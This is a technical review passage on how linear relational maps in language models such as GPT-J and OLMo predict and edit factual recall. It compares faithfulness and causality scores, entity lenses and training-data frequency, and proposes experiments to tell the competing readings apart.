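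*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports a similar gap in OLMo-7B, a newer model. The model names the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits succeed only 44% of the time. Of 24 relations, only this one and the relation between a product and its maker combine high accuracy with much lower causality. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

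Relations that score higher on faithfulness still tend to score higher on causality. With settings chosen for causality, the correlation between the two scores is 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. With settings chosen for faithfulness, the correlation in GPT-J is only 0.74. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this partly to leakage, because the best layer for prediction may be too late for editing.

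A correlation across relations doesn't show that faithfulness and causality agree about individual facts. Both scores are low for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where there are hundreds of possible answers, and this alone would produce some correlation. Merullo and colleagues compared measurements for individual terms in OLMo-7B and found that causality was not strongly correlated with faithfulness or with the log probability that the map gives to the right answer. The only strong correlation was between those last two. Noise in the scores for single terms lowers any correlation, but the result is still a reason not to infer causality from faithfulness, or the reverse.

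Xia and Kalita made this inference, citing the 2023 correlation instead of testing causality for their morphological maps. The 2023 scores for comparatives (0.94), superlatives (0.99) and past tenses (0.97) give them better support. The bias cancels in the edit, so these scores depend on the matrix, which Xia and Kalita consider the most important part of the map for word forms.

### How much a successful edit proves

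An edit needs only a roughly correct direction, since many vectors may make "guitar" more likely than "trumpet" and W† has to produce just one. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) argues that successful steering under familiar conditions is evidence only of local linearity, which ordinary smooth functions have in a small enough region. A step from one musician to another is larger than the small region this argument relies on, but it stays among subjects similar to those used to estimate W.

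The target is also easier than it might be, because o′ comes from a real run on Cat Stevens and so already contains the model's representation of the answer. A skeptic could suspect that the edit merely carries "guitar" back to the subject's position, where later layers pick it up.

The two direct-writing baselines test this suspicion. If carrying the answer back were enough, inserting o′ or the decoder-head row for "guitar" should work as well as the edit, but neither did. So W† must convert the answer into the form that the middle layers use for a subject.

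However, both baselines delete the Davis state, while the edit adds to it. A fairer control would add o′ − o to s, scaled to the length of the real edit. Adding a random vector of that length, or a vector from another relation's W†, would show how specific the direction has to be.

The transpose of W would be another useful control. If u is the decoder-head row for "guitar", the map's contribution to that token's score is u · Ws, which equals (Wᵀu) · s. Moving s along Wᵀu therefore raises the score as fast as possible for a given length of edit, without requiring an inverse. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes how researchers steer with the Jacobian lens in this way. In the two-dimensional example, applying Wᵀ to the measured difference gives (200, 0.001), which points in almost exactly the same direction as the truncated inverse.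 If the transpose worked equally well for real relations, successful edits would confirm the strongest directions of W but provide little evidence about whether the map can be inverted accurately.

Causality also measures only whether an edit produces the requested answer. Changing Davis's instrument should leave his birthplace the same, but the test doesn't cover that. In one published example, the researchers change the past tense of "close" from "closed" to "walked". The only sensible way to get that answer is to replace the verb, so the edit changes the whole subject rather than one of its properties. Ravfogel and colleagues did check the other relations in their small transformer, and most of those answers stayed the same.

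Causality is stricter than faithfulness in one respect. A constant answer can score well on faithfulness, but to score well on causality, an edit has to change the model's answer to a chosen one. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality for this reason when they studied early training checkpoints, which often repeat one token.

### Directions for single answers

The same inverse gives the directions for single answers in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*. For "located in France", Chanin and colleagues compute

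v = mean of W†(o − b)

over training examples with that answer, and scale v to length 1. They call the result a linear relational concept. Since W†(o − b) estimates the subject state that would lead to o, v works as a template for cities in France. To classify a new city, they take the dot product of its state with the template for each country and choose the largest.

To steer the model, they subtract the template for the old answer and add the one for the new. They do this at the subject's last token in every layer, so that later positions can't attend to the unedited state there.

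They also changed how W is estimated. They average the object state over all the tokens of the answer, which helps with names such as "Costa Rica", and take it from layer 21 in Llama2-7b and layer 20 in GPT-J instead of the final layer. The table compares the templates with directions from a support vector machine (SVM), which is a standard linear classifier, and with directions found by averaging the subject states that share an answer.

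| Source of direction | Accuracy, Llama2-7b | Causality, Llama2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted map, final layer and first token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average subject state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The causality scores are not comparable with the 0.81 from 2023. Chanin and colleagues count an edit as successful if the target becomes more probable than the original answer, even if some third token is more probable than both. They also edit every layer and exclude relations such as capitals, where each answer has only one subject.

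The comparison within the table is fair, and it is relevant to the objection about rough directions. A plain average of subject states changes the answer in more than half of cases, so a rough direction is often enough under this lenient criterion, but the inverted map does clearly better. Its advantage over the SVM in causality was statistically significant in all five random splits of the data, in both models. Its advantage in accuracy was reliable only in Llama2-7b, and in one GPT-J split the SVM was significantly more accurate.

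Low rank also works best here, with performance in Llama2-7b peaking at a rank of about 200, which discards over 95% of the singular values. The best subject layer again depends on the purpose, with causality highest at early layers and accuracy rising until layer 19. Because these edits cover every layer, leakage from the subject's last token can't explain why causality is highest at early layers, although information still leaks from the other tokens of a name.

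The size of the edit also needs tuning. In the examples for *Linear-Relational*, Chanin's software package, the multiplier is 3.0 for an edit at one layer and 0.1 for an edit at all layers. According to the documentation, a large multiplier at every layer would outweigh the rest of the state.

The method needs at least one example of each answer, so it can't produce a direction for a country missing from its examples. It also assumes that a correct answer reflects stored knowledge. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, and when it guesses this way, the subject state may contain no direction for "son of Clint Eastwood".

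### Evidence from newer models

The published tests of linear relational concepts go no further than Llama2-7b, and much of the later work on relational maps, including that of Christ and colleagues, measures only prediction. Valer and colleagues leave steering to future work. Merullo and colleagues provide the main extension of the 2023 test, running it on OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. In these models, a relation's causality correlates at 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appear together in the training data. Their usual score is softer and doesn't require the target to rank first, so it can't be compared with the 2023 GPT-J figures.

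Steering with other vectors provides indirect support. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures how accessible a concept is to the model's output layer, then steers with the difference between the average states of two groups. Over 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, accessibility correlated with steering strength at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-7B. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, vectors from the Jacobian lens can also steer a model, whereas the logit lens is of little use for this. Both results suggest that directions tied to the model's own computation are good candidates for editing, though neither tests an inverted relational map.

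## Does the map describe the relation or the subject?

A map can predict a model's answers and guide edits even if it is unclear what the map represents. Hernandez and colleagues interpret it as an approximation of the model's procedure for one relation, such as naming a musician's instrument. Christ and colleagues think it extracts a broad property, such as country or gender, that many relations share. Rohweder and colleagues attribute its success mostly to the subject. In their view, a relation gets a faithful map if the subject state already makes the answer prominent before the prompt mentions the relation. We call these the procedure, property and subject readings.

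### The procedure reading and the attribute lens

On the procedure reading, the early layers collect facts about Miles Davis in the subject state s, and the map approximates the step that retrieves his instrument. Successful edits support this reading because they change the answer by inverting that step. The maps also work on subject states from prompts that contain only a name, so the relation's words don't need to have influenced s.

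Hernandez and colleagues used their maps to build a tool called the attribute lens. It applies one relation's map to any hidden state h and decodes the result:

D(βWh + b).

For the text "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports recovers that Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball, and a lens for universities recovers that he had studied at Princeton. Neither fact is in the text.

They then tested the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood when it would otherwise have answered correctly. One kind of prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. The other states it once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England", in 11,891 prompts of each kind.

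| Prompt | True answer first, model | True answer first, lens | True answer in top three, model | True answer in top three, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Falsehood with instruction | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The lens recovers the true answer about as often as the maps match GPT-J's output on ordinary prompts, which averages 49% when every fact is weighted equally. So the false statements seem to have little effect on what can be decoded from "England" with the map, even though attention could have copied "Oslo" there.

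This evidence fits the subject reading just as well. The model itself answers Oslo in these prompts, so a map that returns London shows that the state at "England" still contains London, rather than how the model reaches its answer. The results for names shown alone are ambiguous in the same way, since they also show that the answer is in the subject state before any relation appears.

A useful control would be to decode the same hidden states with a lens that encodes no relation. If that lens also ranked London near the top, the relation's own map would add little.

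### The property reading and cross-evaluation

Christ and colleagues tested how specific the maps are by applying each one to the subjects of every other relation, a procedure they call cross-evaluation. The results form a table with the entries

F(j, l) = share of relation l's facts that relation j's map gets right.

If each map works only for its own relation, only the diagonal entries, where j = l, are high. If two relations share a map, the entries that pair them are high too.

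For the original 47 relations in GPT-J, most maps score best on their own relation, but several score above 0.7 on another one. Because those 47 relations have little in common, the researchers built a larger set of 79 with deliberate overlaps. In this set, the high scores form blocks of relations whose maps work on one another's subjects.

| Expected group | Sample relations | Result |
|---|---|---|
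| Gender | gender of an occupation, gender of an actor | Two blocks, one for roles and one for names |
| Country | country of a landmark, country where people speak a language | One block |
| Antonyms | opposite of an adjective, opposite of a noun | One block |
| Identity | maker of a chip, mathematician a theorem is named after | One block |
| Age | young of an animal, age associated with an occupation | No block |

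In the identity block, the map only needs to copy part of the subject. When two relations had no property in common, each one's map scored zero on the other. The same block structure appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps extract properties and don't capture fine distinctions between relations.

The gender results only weakly support this. The maps for characteristics, university degrees and occupations score about 0.65 on one another's subjects, but there are only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time.

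Cross-evaluation also transfers the whole map, including its bias. The country relations all have country names as answers, so their maps may work on one another's subjects partly because their biases favor the same words. The age relations, whose answers range from "lamb" to "young", were expected to form a block but did not. Antonyms are better evidence for a shared operation, because the noun and adjective relations have mostly different answers.

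Some pairs of relations also have some answers in common. The capital and largest-city relations share 18 countries, and in nine of them the capital is the largest city. A map that found only capitals would still be right about half the time on largest cities.

The anchor swap in OLMo-3-7B suggests that the property reading fits the matrix better than it fits the whole map. The matrices for capitals and largest cities were nearly interchangeable, but the anchors determined whether the answer was Canberra or Sydney.

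The arithmetic results are harder to reconcile with the property reading. Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3". For unseen relations of this kind, the matrices it generated gave the right answer 96% of the time. The same number must give a different answer under each relation, so extracting a general property of the number isn't enough. However, the network was trained on correct answers, so its matrices show that the hidden states can be mapped to those answers, but don't show how GPT-J adds.

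### The subject reading and two kinds of lens

Rohweder and colleagues based their test on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a given layer, the Jacobian lens uses the matrix

J = mean of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t.

Here h(t) is the hidden state at position t in that layer, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer state at the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Decoding Jh gives a list of words that h tends to make the model produce at position t or later.

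A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes this general tendency with whatever the model is doing in that context. Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts to isolate the tendency. They report that the lens is noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model.

Rohweder and colleagues' entity lens is narrower. It uses the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and computes Jacobians at eight reference subjects of the same type, such as countries. Neither of its two versions has an anchor.

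| Readout | Formula before decoding | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Relational map | mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)] | Facts of one relation |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | Varied text |
| Contrastive entity lens | mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) | "[subject] is known for" |
| Noncontrastive entity lens | mean of Jᵢs | "[subject] is known for" |

The contrastive version was meant to remove what similar subjects have in common. For Russia, compared with Spain and Italy, it should favor "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". But it can also remove the correct answer when the reference subjects share it. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the references were not French speakers and 665 when all eight were. With the noncontrastive version, the median ranks were 64 and 55.

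The researchers ran the contrastive lens at layer 17 of OLMo-3-7B for 28 relations. For each subject, they took the model's answer to the relation prompt and found its rank in the lens's output. They based each relation's score on the median rank. The lens never received the relation's prompt or any of its subject–object pairs, yet its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relational maps.

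The result held under several controls. The correlation rose to 0.76 after controlling for how many subjects share each answer, and to 0.78 after also controlling for how common the answer tokens are. Leaving out all relations about one type of subject at a time, such as people, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

The result depends more on two other choices, how years are scored and how the neutral prompt is worded. The correlation was only 0.42 before the researchers corrected the scoring of birth and election years, where the model and the map had both predicted a space. In Qwen3 8B, eight versions of the neutral prompt gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The wording used for OLMo gave 0.34, and adding a line break before the subject raised this to 0.66. The line break avoids the abnormally large states at the start of a prompt, but the researchers tried these variations after seeing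 low correlations.

The correlation with faithfulness also varies by model.

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Noncontrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

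With so few relations, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the evidence that GPT-J differs from OLMo is weak. The logit lens does better than both entity lenses in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, and about as well as they do in Mistral 7B. This is evidence against the entity lens as a method, but not against the view that the map describes the subject. The logit lens doesn't use a relation either, so its success also suggests that the contents of the subject state matter.

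### How much the relation adds

The correlation shows which relations have faithful maps, but the entity lens can't replace those maps. In OLMo-3-7B, the lens usually ranks the answer well below first place.

| Relation | Faithfulness of the relational map | Median rank of the answer in the entity lens |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 0.89 | 3 |
| Capital of a country | 0.88 | 7 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.95 | 17 |
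| Instrument of a musician | 0.89 | 52 |
| Father of a person | 0.07 | 5,100 |
| Chief executive of a company | 0.05 | 32,000 |

A rank of 52 out of roughly 100,000 tokens means a musician's state makes the instrument fairly prominent. But the relational map ranks that instrument first for 89% of musicians, so its anchor, its matrix or both must contribute something about the relation.

Rohweder and colleagues tested this by replacing the subject term of a relational map with the noncontrastive entity lens and keeping the anchor. For the 24 athletes, correct answers fell only from 22 to 21 with the sport map and from 19 to 18 with the position map. For countries, correct capitals fell from 12 to 7 and correct largest cities from 12 to 4. So a neutral prompt is enough for athletes but not for countries. The matrix from the largest-city relation had preserved 11 of the 12 correct capitals,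 which suggests that the matrix needs to be specific to cities but not to capitals.

They also checked whether the lens reflects what the model tends to write. They had OLMo continue two neutral openings, such as "[subject] is best known for", and recorded how often the correct object appeared. The correct country appeared for 96% of cities, but the correct father appeared for only 11% of people. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the correct object in its top five.

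The view that the map describes the subject has weaker support at the level of individual facts. If a map succeeds because the subject makes the answer prominent, it should do best on the facts that the lens ranks highest. But within each relation, the correlation between the two rankings has a median of only 0.24 and ranges from −0.40 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens such as "University". This is plausible for the lowest correlations, which come from universities, occupations and instruments, but they haven't shown that cleaner data would raise the median.

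### Frequency in the training data

If subjects make some facts more prominent than others, training data could be the reason. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tests this link. Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for about 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted how often each subject-object pair occurred in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they used counts of co-occurrence within whole documents.

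Averaged over a relation's facts, this count correlates more strongly with causality (0.82) than subject frequency (0.66) or object frequency (0.59) alone. Average causality exceeds 0.9 for relations whose pairs occur together, on average, more than roughly

- 1,000 times in OLMo-7B
- 2,000 times in GPT-J
- 4,000 times in OLMo-1B.

The OLMo thresholds held at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and two trillion training tokens, so a relation can have a good map early in training if its facts are common enough. Some relations below the thresholds also have good maps. The researchers suggest that larger models may need fewer repetitions, but they don't draw that conclusion from three models. They also make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining the models on altered data.

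In the newer OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found weaker correlations between faithfulness and frequency counts. The rank correlation was 0.46 for how often the subject and object appear in the same document, 0.57 for how often the object appears, and 0.14 for how often the subject appears. The entity lens predicted faithfulness better than any of these counts.

Frequency fits both readings. If the training text often mentions a country with its capital, the model should represent the two together, as the subject reading suggests. But more examples of a relation also give the model more chances to learn a general procedure for completing it. One result from Merullo and colleagues favors a general procedure. At one point in training, edits for the relation between a food and its country succeeded 65% of the time, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. The map seems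 to have formed before the model could recall most of the facts, though the two percentages measure different things.

The link is again weaker for single facts. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on the map's scores and the model's own probabilities to estimate how often terms occur in the training data. About 70% of its estimates for objects alone were within a factor of ten of the true count, but its estimates for subject–object pairs were little better than always guessing the average.

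### A subject vector that contains every answer

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the procedure and subject readings can both be true of the same model. In their setting, there are N subjects and R relations, and each relation randomly assigns every subject a different answer from a shared list of N. They show that a one-layer transformer can store all N × R facts in vectors with only

6R log₂ N + 1

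coordinates. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this comes to 1,153.

The proof gives each answer a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1, chosen so that the codes are easy to tell apart. A subject's vector contains the codes of all its answers, one block per relation. For Davis, one block would encode the trumpet and another his birthplace. The vector is also a sum of attribute vectors, each nonzero only in its own block.

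The vector for relation number j contains the number j in its last coordinate. Attention adds the subject and relation vectors, and a small MLP transforms each entry x of block k into

max(0, x − 2|j − k|) − max(0, −x − 2|j − k|).

In the requested block, k equals j, so the formula returns x unchanged. In every other block, it subtracts at least 2 from numbers no greater than 1, so both terms are zero. Adding the blocks together leaves the code for the requested answer. The MLP contains no facts and only selects among those in the subject vector.

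Small transformers trained on such facts learned a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough. The attribute vectors overlapped, but a separate linear map for each relation could still recover them almost perfectly. The researchers then froze the trained network, invented new facts and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The network answered many questions about these facts correctly.

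When the vectors were too small to hold all the facts, most wrong answers belonged to the right subject but to a different relation. These made up 78 to 84% of errors in models with 24 to 48 dimensions, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

For a fixed relation, this selection is exactly linear on the subject vectors, so its Jacobian is the same for every subject. The map would describe the procedure for that relation, as Hernandez and colleagues propose, and all the facts would come from the subject vector.

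The theorem doesn't explain why maps succeed for some relations and fail for others. In its construction, every answer is equally prominent, so every relation would have a perfect map. In a pretrained model, a map may fail because the answer is much less prominent than others, which is the explanation under the subject reading. It may also fail because the model needs a nonlinear step to retrieve the answer, as Hernandez and colleagues suggest for companies' chief executives.

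### Experiments that would separate the readings

The readings lead to different predictions when two relations have the same subjects and possible answers. The maps for mothers and fathers almost never work, so a better pair to test may be country of birth and country of death, using only people for whom the two differ and the model knows both. Albert Einstein, for example, was born in Germany and died in the United States.

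The experimenter would estimate a map for each relation and give both maps the same anchor, so that only their matrices could distinguish birth from death. Under the procedure reading, one map should return Germany and the other the United States. If the matrices extract only a general country property, both maps should return the same country. This result is also possible under the subject reading, in which case the shared answer should be the country that an entity lens ranks higher.

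To separate the property reading from the subject reading, an experimenter has to control how prominent each fact is. They could train a small language model on invented people, each with a country of birth and a country of death. For half of these people, the training text would mention the birth country often and the death country rarely, and for the other half it would do the reverse. Both relations would then have the same mix of common and rare facts.

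The test would cover only facts that the model recalls correctly, about people who weren't used to estimate the maps. If the subject reading is right, each map should work better for the people whose relevant fact appeared often in training. If prominence doesn't matter once the model knows a fact, each map should work equally well for both halves of the group. Applying the birth map to the death relation would then show whether the model has learned a separate procedure for each relation or one way of extracting a country.
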